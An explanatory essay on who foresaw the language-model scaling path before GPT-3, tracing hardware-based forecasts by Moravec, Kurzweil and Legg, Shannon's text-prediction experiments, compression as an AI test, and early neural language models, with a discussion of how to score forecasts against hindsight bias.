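# Who anticipated the language-model scaling path before GPT-3

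## What was the scaling path, and what counts as anticipating it?

The scaling path is the route that leading developers have followed since 2020 toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most of the intellectual work that people do. They train very large neural networks to predict text, using more computing power for each generation, and then add other kinds of training. The turning point came in May 2020, when *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, an OpenAI program that continues whatever text a user gives it. The independent writer Gwern Branwen reported in the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the result surprised most observers, Branwen included. Some people had expected at least parts of it, although it is easy to misremember having expected something after it happens.

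### How a language model learns

A neural network is a program built from many simple units in layers. Each unit receives numbers from the layer before it, multiplies each by a strength, adds up the results and passes a new number on. These strengths are the network's parameters, and no programmer chooses them. During training, an algorithm runs the network on an example, measures how far the output was from the right answer, which researchers call the loss, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. It repeats this a very large number of times, with one example after another.

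A language model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens in a text, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Its loss on one token is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the token that came next. If the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model assigned "Paris" a probability of 80 percent, the loss on that word is about 0.22. If the probability were 1 percent, the loss would be about 4.6. The text itself contains the right answers, so a model can be trained on ordinary web pages and books without anyone labeling them.

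Text prediction of this kind is a form of pretraining, which means training a model on a broad task before putting it to particular uses. Before GPT-3, developers normally then fine-tuned the model by training it further on thousands of labelled examples of one task, such as answering questions about a passage. They repeated this step with new examples for each new task.

The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), made very large language models practical. Most earlier language networks were recurrent, meaning they processed text one word at a time, with each step waiting for the one before. A transformer uses a mechanism called attention, which computes how relevant each word is to each other word and combines information according to those weights. During training, it can process all positions in the text at once, which suits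 the graphics chips (GPUs) that researchers use to train networks. Vaswani and colleagues built the transformer for translation and trained their largest version for three and a half days on eight GPUs. They made no claim about general AI, and inventing the central machinery of the scaling path does not by itself count as anticipating the path.

### GPT-3

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, about 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. Its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens, mostly from web pages, with some books and Wikipedia. From these two numbers one can work out the training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations that the training took. Each token costs about two operations per parameter on the way forward through the network, one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the algorithm works out the adjustments,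 costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

6 × (1.746 × 10^11 parameters) × (3 × 10^11 tokens) ≈ 3.14 × 10^23 operations

Training compute is usually measured in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or about 8.6 × 10^19 operations. Training GPT-3 took about 3,640 petaflop/s-days. By the estimates in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" and "Attention Is All You Need", that is roughly 14,000 times the compute used to train the largest translation transformer of 2017.

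Very little else was new. Brown and colleagues kept GPT-2's architecture apart from a change in the pattern of attention, and they trained GPT-3 only to predict text. They wanted to test few-shot learning, in which the model does a new task from examples in its input, with no change to its parameters. For example, a user might type some sums with their answers, then one more sum without an answer, and let the model continue the text. They typically gave the model 10 to 100 examples, as many as would fit in the input.

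Given examples, GPT-3 added two-digit numbers correctly every time and three-digit numbers 80.2 percent of the time. To check whether the model had memorised the sums, the researchers searched its training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions and found 17. On 374 analogy questions from the SAT, the American college entrance test, GPT-3 scored 65.2 percent, compared with an average of 57 percent among college applicants. But it did no better than chance at judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and it could hardly ever restore a word spelled backwards.

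Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on the same number of tokens, so the effect of size is fairly easy to isolate. The loss fell along a smooth curve, close to the one that earlier, smaller models had traced. Arithmetic accuracy did not improve as smoothly. The second-largest model, with 13 billion parameters, got two-digit sums right only about half the time and scored below 10 percent on the other arithmetic tasks except two-digit subtraction. Someone could therefore have predicted GPT-3's loss quite accurately without knowing that it would be able to add.

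Researchers disputed even whether the gains would continue. LAMBADA tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, which is hard to guess without the whole paragraph. Other researchers had noted that doubling model size had recently improved the best score by only 1.5 percent, and had concluded that enlarging hardware and data by orders of magnitude was "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the best score from 68 percent to 76 percent without examples, and to 86.4 percent with them. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarizes a workshop where participants still found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from larger models and more data.

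GPT-3's developers wrote that scaling pure text prediction was likely to hit limits. They suggested learning goals from human judgements, adding images, and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. Such additions are now part of the path. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), progress used to come largely from bigger models and more data and computing power in initial training, but now comes increasingly from later training and from extra computation at the time of use. A 2019 forecast that text prediction alone would produce AGI therefore described a slightly different path from the one developers took.

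### Five claims in one forecast

Two judgements in Branwen's essay seem to conflict. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted quantitatively that these abilities would appear where they did, but also calls the whole development easily predicted if one had listened to the right people. Both can be true because they concern different forecasts. A researcher could be right for twenty years about cheap computing and large networks without foreseeing that a text predictor would learn to add.

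"Anticipating the scaling path" is really a bundle of at least five claims, and each needs its own score.

| Short name | The claim | What someone who denied it might expect |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Computing power would grow and be decisive | Progress that depends mainly on new ideas |
| Networks | General-purpose trained networks would suffice | Hand-coded knowledge, or a brain rebuilt module by module |
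| Regular gains | Gains from scale would be regular and continue | Returns that fade beyond a certain size |
| Text | Text prediction would be the central training task | Agents that learn in games or simulated worlds |
| General AI | The result would lead toward AGI within decades | Better translation and search, and little more |

A single yes-or-no verdict on whether someone anticipated the scaling path would be misleading, because people could be right about some parts of it and miss others. A researcher in 2016 might have thought that computing power was the bottleneck and that large networks would reach AGI by self-play, in which agents improve by competing with copies of themselves. That researcher would have been right about compute but missed the role of text. Another might have expected enormous networks to learn mainly from video or from controlling a robot's body, and also seen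 no special role for language. An engineer might have committed entirely to text prediction because it would make a good product, without considering AGI.

The scaling hypothesis holds that simple neural networks become generally intelligent when made large enough and trained on enough varied data, which need not be text. Branwen distinguishes a strong version, in which a suitable network behaves in ever more sophisticated ways as it grows, from a weak version, in which researchers must still find the right algorithm for each part of the mind and can then enlarge each part. The idea that a model must come to understand the world to predict text well enough is a further claim, which Branwen calls the pretraining thesis and had long found unconvincing.

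Another reason to score the five claims separately is that a forecaster could have judged most of them well and still thought the full path unlikely. Someone who gave each claim even odds and treated them as independent would have put all five together at about 3 percent. A consistent forecaster would have gone higher, because the claims support one another (regular gains make buying compute more attractive, for instance).

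### What counts as evidence

The cut-off is GPT-3's publication, so a statement from June 2020 or later counts as a reaction. The date also matters much among earlier statements, because anyone writing in the spring of 2020 could already see GPT-2 and the first scaling laws for language models, which are fitted formulas that relate loss to model size, data and compute.

The best evidence is a dated document, such as a paper, a blog post, an email or a recorded talk. Branwen asked people who were still sure that AGI was far off whether they had predicted "in writing" capabilities like GPT-3's. The same question applies to people who say they anticipated those capabilities. Web pages need some care, because authors revise them and may not date the changes. Branwen's 2020 essay, for example, now includes an editorial insertion dated October 2025.

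Reports from the time come next. The contributions list of the GPT-3 paper, for example, credits Jared Kaplan and Sam McCandlish with having initially predicted that a giant language model would show continued gains. This carries some weight because colleagues who were there vouched for it within months, but they already knew the result. Such reports can also get simple facts wrong. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) dates the unveiling of GPT-3 to July 2020, two months after the paper.

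Recollection is the weakest evidence because people tend to misremember their predictions once they believe they know the outcome. In 1972, in an experiment reported in *I Knew It Would Happen* (1974), Fischhoff and Beyth asked Israeli students for the odds of fifteen possible outcomes of President Nixon's visit to China or to the Soviet Union. After the trip, they asked the students, without warning, to reproduce their numbers. About three-quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened, with the share at 67 percent after two weeks and 84 percent after three to six months. The classes were small, and the students had no reputation at stake. People who now recall what they thought about language models in 2018 are looking back over many more years, and they often have a good deal to gain from having been right. In their review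 *Hindsight Bias* (2012), Roese and Vohs describe the general problem as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event, and count more than 800 scholarly papers on it.

People can also remember events as happening faster than they did. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, one of GPT-3's authors, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that after scaling laws and GPT-3 "suddenly everyone realized we should scale". But in late October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3 was announced, Branwen noted that no other model had come near its size. Large models take months to build, so the two accounts do not strictly contradict each other, but Sutskever gave his more than five years after GPT-3 was announced.

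A dated statement may be too vague to score. In 1949 the science fiction writer Robert Heinlein forecast that space travel would come "much sooner" than in fifty years. Karnofsky (2022) published scores for such forecasts in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, and this one was marked wrong because the scorer took it to mean mass travel. A reader objected that it need not mean that. They agreed on what had happened in space but not on whether Heinlein had been right.

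Two invented forecasts, both set in 2017, show what specificity adds. One researcher writes: "Computers will keep getting faster, and one day machines will understand language." Another writes: "By the end of 2021 somebody will train a network of over 100 billion parameters purely to predict text. Shown a few worked examples, it will add three-digit numbers correctly more than half the time. I put this at 40 percent." The first mentions compute but has no date or measure, so it fits almost any future. The second could have failed because nobody paid for the training, because the gains stopped, or because the loss kept falling but the model still got the sums wrong. GPT-3 would have met it. The second forecast contains nothing about AGI, so its author would deserve no credit for anticipating that.

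Whether forecasters acted on their forecasts also matters. Branwen estimated that training GPT-3 cost about $5 million, and a laboratory that commits money on that scale, or a researcher who changes fields, gives better evidence of belief than a remark on a panel. Action shows how firmly someone held a view, but much less about whether their reasons were good. Inaction is harder to interpret. A university researcher in 2018 had no way to train such a model, so failing to do so is only weak evidence of doubt. It is stronger evidence in the case of a company that owned the hardware.

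People appear in histories of GPT-3 largely because something they wrote came true, and among enough forecasters a few will be right by luck. Karnofsky tried to avoid this problem by commissioning a study of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Heinlein, reasoning that they were not famous merely for being right. The people credited with anticipating the scaling path have mostly been selected for their successes already. The best available correction is to read their failed forecasts alongside their successful ones, and to compare both with what the rest of the field was writing in the same years.

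## Did forecasts based on computer power see it coming?

The oldest argument for expecting AGI in the 2020s is about hardware. It uses three estimates: how much computing a human brain does, how much computing a given sum of money buys today, and how fast that amount is growing. Together they give the date when that sum will buy as much computing as a brain does. The roboticist Hans Moravec made this calculation several times from the 1970s on. His dates changed, so the early attempts deserve as much attention as the one people now quote.

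### A million-fold gap

Moravec was a doctoral student at Stanford, trying to make a computer see, when he wrote *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976), which compared the laboratory's computer, a PDP-10, with human eyesight. He estimated that the visual system applies about 10,000 simple operations, such as picking out edges, to a million-point image every second. The PDP-10 needed 160 seconds for one of them, so it was 1.6 million times too slow. A second estimate, based on the number of neurons and how often each can fire, also gave a factor of roughly a million.

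Electronics had been getting ten times cheaper every five years, and Moravec expected the new microprocessors to make computing a thousand times cheaper over the next ten years. A million dollars already bought a thousand small computers, each a little weaker than a PDP-10. He therefore expected the same money to buy the equivalent of a million of them by 1986, which would put human-level computing power within reach.

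The prediction failed badly. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, put the price of a workstation about as fast as a PDP-10 at around $10,000 in the mid-1980s, so a million dollars bought a hundred of them. Bare processors would have been cheaper, but nowhere near ten thousand times cheaper. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled a forecast that is much easier to defend, in which the job would take ten years, an Apollo-scale effort and a few billion dollars. The 1976 essay gives the ten years but a price of one million dollars, though he may have had a 1974 draft in mind.

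Moravec also compared AI with early aviation. Engineers learned aerodynamics by flying bad aeroplanes, and they could do that only once they had strong enough engines. "With enough power anything will fly," he wrote. Faster computers would likewise let researchers try schemes that were hopeless on a PDP-10 and see which worked.

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research and Moravec's supervisor, was unconvinced. In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), he wrote that current ideas might fail even with a billion times more power, and that present computers might be enough if somebody programmed them well, though he conceded that the shortest path could include the million-fold increase. He also pointed out that a slow computer can do what a fast one does, only later. On Moravec's numbers, a PDP-10 should fully process one picture in 160,000 seconds,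 or about two days, and Moravec had already used several times that much computer time. If speed were all that was missing, Moravec should have been able to show a working vision program already.

This is a good objection to Moravec's claim that brute-force solutions to most AI problems were already known. It weakens the aviation argument much less, because a researcher who waits two days for each result cannot test many ideas.

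### From the retina to the 2020s

By 1998 Moravec had made a more careful calculation. He started from the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because researchers knew fairly well what it computes and had written programs that do the same thing. Speeds are in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second.

1 million edge and motion detections × 100 instructions each × 10 images a second = 10^9 instructions a second = 1,000 MIPS

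1,000 MIPS × 100,000 (the brain's volume divided by the retina's) = 100 million MIPS = 10^14 instructions a second

Moravec made a loose check of the result against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue played chess at the equivalent of 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess.

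Moravec expected supercomputers to be powerful enough soon, but he thought nobody would use a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person when real people were plentiful. AI would have to wait until a brain's worth of computing, which he put at 100 million MIPS, cost about $1,000. In 1990, $1,000 bought 1 MIPS, so reaching that point would take 26.6 doublings. If computing per dollar doubles every year, as Moravec believed it did by the late 1990s, the date is 2017. At the 1980s pace of eighteen months it is 2030, and at the earlier pace of two years it is 2043. Moravec wrote that computers suitable for humanlike robots would appear in the 2020s.

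That date was for hardware, and Moravec expected machines to need about another half century to match people at everything. He urged patience when the website Robot Books pointed out, in *Interview with Hans Moravec* (1998), that he still put human-level robots forty years away, as he had in his 1988 book.

Other people's estimates of the brain's computing power differed widely. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (Hanson, Sandberg and others, 1998), the computational neuroscientist Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusual tissue and that its neurons are packed differently from the brain's. He counted signals between groups of neurons in the cortex and got 10 billion MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and popular writer on the future, multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations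 a second per connection. He got 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, two hundred times Moravec's figure.

Yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach that level by about 2020, and a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029. He could combine a larger target with an earlier date partly because he believed that the growth rate was itself rising. Even a hundredfold error in the brain estimate is only 6.6 doublings, which moves the date by about seven years if computing power doubles yearly and by ten if it doubles every eighteen months. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew on several such estimates in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) and still made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. But while the hardware date is robust to such errors, that gives no reason to think that matching the brain's computing power is the right milestone for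 AI.

Moravec did see that training and use call for different machines. He described big computers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own, which would process large training sets and then copy the results into every robot. His numbers fit GPT-3 surprisingly well. A computer that does 10^14 operations a second would need about a hundred years for GPT-3's training, and one a thousand times faster would need about five weeks. (An instruction in Moravec's sense and an arithmetic operation on a graphics chip are only roughly comparable.)

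Moravec was wrong about who would pay for AI. When a reader suggested spending twenty million dollars or more on it straight away, he replied that nobody saw enough need to, and that he was happy "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". OpenAI spent millions of dollars training GPT-3 before a computer as powerful as a human brain cost $1,000.

### Hardware without algorithms

Moravec also had to explain why AI had achieved so little while computers improved so quickly. He argued that AI researchers had seen almost none of the improvement. General computing power grew a hundred-thousand-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the machines that ran AI programs stayed at about 1 MIPS, because laboratories with tight budgets and more researchers to equip bought cheaper computers instead of faster ones. AI had therefore "marked time" for thirty years. He contrasted this with chess, where computer companies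 lent programmers their best machines for the publicity, and programs improved steadily from the 1950s until Deep Blue.

The economist Robin Hanson doubted that one could generalize from chess. He wrote that many AI researchers had avoided chess, vision and speech because those fields looked limited by computing power. They had chosen problems that seemed limited by how much knowledge someone had put into the program, and Hanson saw no particular reason for faster machines to help with those. He also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and give the rest supercomputers. In Moravec's toy model, a thousand researchers with ordinary workstations would have enough computing power for full AI in year 20, while ten researchers with supercomputers, on the same total budget, would have it in year 14. But Moravec did not believe that ten people could do enough trial and error by then.

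The physicist Włodzisław Duch made the standard objection that a machine needs the right structure as well as speed. He pointed to the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese program that had promised huge numbers of logical inferences per second and produced little.

Moravec replied that evolution had found intelligence by trial and error, in small steps, and that engineers could repeat the search at a speed that depended on computing power. Shane Legg made the same point a decade later, calling computing power "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". More computing power also makes less efficient algorithms practical.

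The history since then mostly supports the reply. The deep learning boom began in 2012 with AlexNet, an image-recognition network that a graduate student trained on two consumer graphics cards. *The Scaling Hypothesis* puts the cost of the whole computer at perhaps $1,500, close to the price at which Moravec had expected progress to pick up. Neural networks were decades old by then, and cheap hardware let one student find out what a large one could do. But the critics were partly right, because GPT-3 also needed the transformer, which did not yet exist in 1998 or 2012.

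### Legg's dates

Legg made the most exact forecasts of this kind. In 2009 he was a researcher in London working partly in neuroscience, and the next year he co-founded the AI company DeepMind. *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) gave a probability distribution for when roughly human-level AGI would arrive. The most likely year was 2025 and the average was 2028, with 90 percent of the probability between 2018 and 2036. He had already been predicting 2025 for ten years. He also expected the fastest supercomputer to reach about 10^18 operations a second by 2020, and the fastest that year reached a little under half of that.

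By this time Legg thought hardware was unlikely to be the obstacle. A PC with two good graphics cards could already do about 10^13 operations a second, a tenth of Moravec's figure for the brain, so the main question was whether researchers would find the right algorithms. He proposed using the brain as a guide to the design. One part would be reinforcement learning, and neuroscientists told him that within ten years they would understand how the brain does it. The design would also need a counterpart to the cortex, the brain's outer layer. Legg guessed that machine learning would supply this within ten years too, from deep belief networks (an early kind of many-layered neural network) and other models that learn to generate data unfolding over time. A language model loosely fits that description, but he did not mention text.

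Legg had made a similar forecast in a talk on Halloween 2009. According to *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009), written two days later, he expected that by the early 2020s desktop computers would perform 10^15 operations a second and many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, but that there would be no practical theory of how to make it safe.

In a comment on Legg's blog post, Carl Shulman, a writer on AI risk, asked how anyone could be 90 percent sure of an eighteen-year window when equally qualified people, such as the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum, disagreed. Legg answered, "Let's hope that he's right." In a 2011 interview, Legg still gave a 50 percent chance by 2028 but moved the end of his range later, reaching 90 percent only by 2050.

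On the last day of 2011 he added a nearer prediction. Within eight years he expected an impressive "proto-AGI", a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned instead of programmed, that could also solve simple new problems. By the end of 2019 researchers had learned systems for each of these abilities, but no one had combined them in one system. DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could chat, describe images, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, came in 2022, and it did not process sound. His prediction was still much closer than most forecasts of that sort.

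Legg's main date has hardly moved. He gave even odds of minimal AGI by 2028 in an interview with Hannah Fry, described in The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. He means an artificial agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, and he expects full AGI three to six years later. "Roughly human level" in 2009 and "minimal AGI" now may not be the same target, and the deadline is still a year away. Still, it is unusual to hold one date through years when most colleagues thought it absurd, and Moravec's dates had kept slipping.

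### What the machines would learn from

Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg all wrote long before GPT-3 that computing power would grow and matter enormously, and that AGI was at most decades away. These are two of the five claims in the forecast, and the three writers have a much weaker record on the rest.

*The Scaling Hypothesis* lists Moravec and Legg among a few "diehard connectionists" (connectionism is an older name for neural-network research). That gives Moravec too much credit, because in 1998 he told Sandberg that designs more specialized than neural nets seemed "much superior for robots", though he did expect robots to learn most of what they knew from examples. The label fits Legg better, since he wanted large learned networks, but as parts of a design that people would still have to work out. Kurzweil expected much of the software to come from scanning the brain and copying its methods.

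Moravec came closest to the claim about regular gains. He listed what robot vision could do at each level of computing power. It could follow a white line at 1 MIPS, track complex patches at 10 MIPS, and follow a road at 100 MIPS. But people had written a different program for each level, so the list isn't evidence that one design keeps improving as it grows. When asked in 2011 how fast a human-level machine might improve itself, Legg said that even ideal algorithms might get strongly diminishing returns from more computing power, and that nobody knew.

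None of the three proposed text prediction as the way to train a general AI. Moravec described reading and speech programs as applications that faster computers had made possible. Kurzweil thought machines would read everything people had written, but only after learning to understand language. In the 2011 interview, Legg named a milestone that would mean AGI was near: a machine that learns a wide range of games from raw perception and carries what it learned from one to another.

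Moravec may still explain how he came to trust computing power so early. In April 2026, a journalist secured an interview with him after almost two decades of public silence. Branwen used AI models to prepare a list of questions for it, *30 Questions for Hans Moravec* (2026), including one about what convinced him in the 1970s. The list has no answers, so his papers from the time are still better evidence.

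Moravec's exchange with Hanson comes closest to identifying text as a source of data for AI. Moravec had said that human intuition takes "Teraops as well as Terabytes of accumulated knowledge", and Hanson asked whether faster computers would help supply the terabytes. Moravec answered that AI would need far more data gathering than anyone had attempted, and that he hoped a commercial robot industry would do it. Neither mentioned the text that people were already putting on the web.

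## Why did anyone think predicting text could lead to general AI?

People who studied communication and data compression developed the case for predicting text, starting with a guessing game. Their work was separate from the hardware forecasts.

### Shannon's guessing game

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wanted to know how predictable English is. For *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he had a person guess an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time, counting spaces as letters, and revealed the correct letter after each guess. In one passage, the person guessed 89 of 129 letters correctly, or 69 percent. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where the text could continue in the most ways. In another test, the person could see the previous 100 letters and kept guessing until they got the next one right. Their first guess was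 correct 80 times out of 100.

Shannon's measure of predictability, in bits, is the same as a language model's loss calculated with base-2 logarithms. The loss is one bit if the model gives the right letter a probability of one half, and two bits if it gives it a quarter. A predictor that treats all 27 symbols as equally likely has a loss of 4.76 bits per character. The loss falls to 4.03 if the predictor uses the frequency of each letter, and to 3.32 if it also uses the frequency of each pair of letters. From the number of guesses people needed, Shannon calculated that the entropy of English, the lowest average loss any predictor could reach, is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character given the previous 100 letters.

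The range is wide because guesses show which letters a person thinks are most likely, but not how confident the person is. Someone whose first guess is "e" may be 99 percent or 30 percent sure of it. In 1978 Cover and King asked people to bet on the next letter instead, and got 1.3 bits from their combined bets. Matt Mahoney, a computer scientist at the Florida Institute of Technology, thought this was too high because people bet too much on unlikely outcomes. In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, he had a program play Shannon's guessing game and concluded that the true figure was 1.1 bits or less.

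### Prediction as compression

Shannon also saw that a predictor can shorten a text. If a dash replaced every letter a person guessed correctly, an identical twin who would make exactly the same guesses could restore the original.

Modern compression programs do this with arithmetic coding. The program starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, at each character, multiplies its width by the probability it had given that character. At the end it stores one number from inside the remaining interval. Better predictions leave a wider interval, so a shorter number is enough. The length of the compressed file almost exactly equals the predictor's total loss, so it measures how well the program predicted the text. A million characters take 250,000 bytes at 2 bits each and 125,000 bytes at 1 bit each.

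In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff described an ideal predictor. It considers every computer program that could have produced the data so far, halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length, and predicts by weighted vote. The Hutter Prize's *Human Knowledge Compression Contest* illustrates the idea with a thousand digits of pi. They look random, but anyone who recognises them can replace them with a short program and also predict the next digit. In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended the theory to an ideal agent, AIXI, which uses Solomonoff's method to predict how the world will respond to each possible action and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. If AIXI is the right model of intelligence, then intelligence is mostly prediction.

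Nobody can run AIXI, because no program can find the shortest description of arbitrary data. Hutter also devised a restricted version that a computer could run in principle, but its running time doubles with every bit of program length allowed, as Mahoney notes in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*. There are about 10^301 possible programs of 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes.

### Mahoney's test and the Hutter Prize

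Mahoney applied the theory to ordinary English. Mahoney (1999), in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence*, proposed compression as a substitute for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Completing "Roses are ___", he argued, seems to take the same knowledge as answering "What are roses?" In his later *Rationale* he spelled out why. Suppose a machine could compute how likely people are to write any given text. For a question q and an answer a, it could then calculate

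P(a given q) = P(q followed by a) / P(q)

and choose its answers with those probabilities. It would answer as people do, and the judge could not pick it out. This is very close to how people now use language models. Mahoney had published the formula by July 2009 at the latest, and a version of the page from August 2006 already has the claim that ideal compression would pass the Turing test.

He also had some evidence. In 1999 he took Thomas Hardy's novel *Far from the Madding Crowd* and swapped pairs of phrases, pairs of words, or letters within words. The swaps are reversible, so the information stays the same, but they disrupt meaning, grammar or spelling. They generally worsened compression more for the better compressors, which suggests that those programs did better partly because they used grammar and meaning.

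Around 2000, in *The Cost of Natural Language Modeling*, Mahoney plotted more than thirty published models by size and loss and compared them with Shannon's range. He concluded that AI was close to being solved and would take 10^8 to 10^10 characters of text. GPT-3's 300 billion tokens come to about 10^12 characters, a hundred times his upper estimate. Mahoney was far ahead of Moravec and Legg on the role of text, but he later argued against a benchmark of more than a gigabyte, because with more text a program could count phrases instead of learning rules. He was content to let computing power grow while the amount of text stayed fixed.

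In 2006 Hutter offered 50,000 euros in prizes for compressing the first 100 megabytes of a copy of Wikipedia. According to the Hutter Prize's *500'000€ Prize for Compressing Human Knowledge*, the best result fell from 1.466 bits per character that year to 1.319 in May 2007. On the news site Slashdot, the user Baldrson announced in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that this had almost reached the top of the range Shannon estimated for human prediction. The next winner got below 1.3 bits in 2009, and by 2017 the record was 1.225, but the programs showed no sign of general intelligence.

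As Mahoney pointed out, nobody had measured how well people predict the Wikipedia file, so the threshold was never sound. Shannon's subjects had guessed a biography of Thomas Jefferson without punctuation or capital letters. The Wikipedia file includes both, along with formatting tags that are easy to predict and user IDs that are hard to predict.

The prize also steered contestants away from the scaling path. The size of the decompression program counts toward the total, which rules out a network with billions of stored parameters. The current rules also exclude graphics chips and allow only one processor core, because Hutter wants to reward ideas over spending. A contest compressor starts untrained and learns as it reads the file, whereas a language model is trained in advance. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) treats the pretrained case as more relevant to measuring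 the entropy of English.

### What the last fraction of a bit contains

By 2011 simple models that count short sequences of letters had reached 1.46 bits per character, against about 1.25 for people. Collobert, Weston and colleagues (2011), in *Natural Language Processing (almost) from Scratch*, asked whether a machine could learn grammar and "the nature of the world by leveraging the 0.2 bits per character" between the two. It sounds like far too little room. A short story shows why it might be enough:

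"Mary was back in Paris, the capital of France. She put her keys in the drawer and went out. While she was away, Chuck moved them to the shelf. When she came home, she looked for her keys in the drawer."

The story has about 200 characters. If all 27 symbols are equally likely, predicting it takes about 950 bits. By Shannon's figures, a model that has learned which words exist and how common they are needs only about 430, so spelling and vocabulary save more than 500 bits. Grammar saves less. If it rules out half of the plausible words at every step, it saves one bit per word, or about 40 in all. Choosing "She" over "He" at the start of the second sentence saves a single bit compared with tossing a coin. A model that predicts a country after "the capital of", but treats about 200 countries as equally likely, needs 7.6 more bits than a model that has learned the relevant fact.

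The last word depends on what Mary believes. The keys are on the shelf, but she didn't see Chuck move them. A model that has narrowed the choice to "drawer" and "shelf" and gives each a probability of one half loses one bit, or 0.005 bits per character averaged over the story. If one passage in a thousand depends on a mistaken belief, getting all of them right lowers the average loss by 0.000005 bits per character. Learning spelling and vocabulary lowers it about half a million times as much, though a very crude program can learn them.

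*The Scaling Hypothesis* describes a model improving through similar stages and concludes that the last bits require the most intelligence, but Branwen wrote it after GPT-3. The Mary and Chuck example comes from Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and now runs Anthropic. In 2023 he told Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that a model must solve such problems to predict the next word. He recalled believing this in the abstract until GPT-1, OpenAI's 2018 language model, convinced him, but he was speaking five years later.

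Collobert and colleagues raised this question in print nine years before GPT-3 but did not pursue it. Because frequent phrases dominate the average prediction score, they thought that measuring small gains in prediction might take a prohibitive amount of text. They instead trained their network to score a real phrase higher than the same phrase with its middle word replaced. After four weeks of training on 631 million words of Wikipedia, the network had grouped "France" with "Austria" and "Belgium", and what it had learned improved results on all four language tasks they tried.

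Their worry applies more to measuring the loss than to learning from it. During training, a wrong prediction about Mary's drawer adds as much to the loss as any other wrong prediction that gave the correct word the same probability, so learning depends on how often such cases come up. If they made up one passage in a thousand, 631 million words would contain about 15,000 of them, and GPT-3's training text would contain about six million.

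A model trained on human writing could also exceed human ability. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors who record the case histories of patients with a new disease that the doctors don't understand. They can easily write down what happened to each patient, but predicting it from the earlier part of the record would require understanding the disease better than they do.

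### The first neural evidence

Neural networks had predicted text since at least the 1990s. Following 1996 work by Schmidhuber and Heil, Mahoney (2000) built a compressor around a network that looked at only the last five characters. *Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling* (Jozefowicz, Vinyals and colleagues, 2016), from Google's AI research group Google Brain, trained much larger recurrent networks on about 800 million words and scored them by perplexity. A perplexity of 30 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 30 equally likely words.

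Their best single model cut the record perplexity from 51.3 to 30.0, and a combination of models reached 23.7. "Unsurprisingly, size matters," they wrote. Perplexity fell from 54.1 to 43.7 as they enlarged the main layer from 512 units to 2,048, and their best models were the largest that would fit in a graphics chip's memory. The best one had about a billion parameters, and its advantage over a counting model was largest on rare words, which give a counting model few examples to count. *Entropy Rate Estimation for Markov Chains with Large State Space* (2018) estimated that the best models on this benchmark were still at least 0.89 bits per word above the lowest possible loss.

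Jozefowicz and colleagues wrote that language models trained on vast amounts of data extract knowledge from it, and that a very good model of language would need to be large. They wanted better translation and speech recognition, and did not mention general AI. Their data could not have tested the Mary story, because the benchmark's sentences are shuffled and a model cannot learn from them how one sentence relates to the next.

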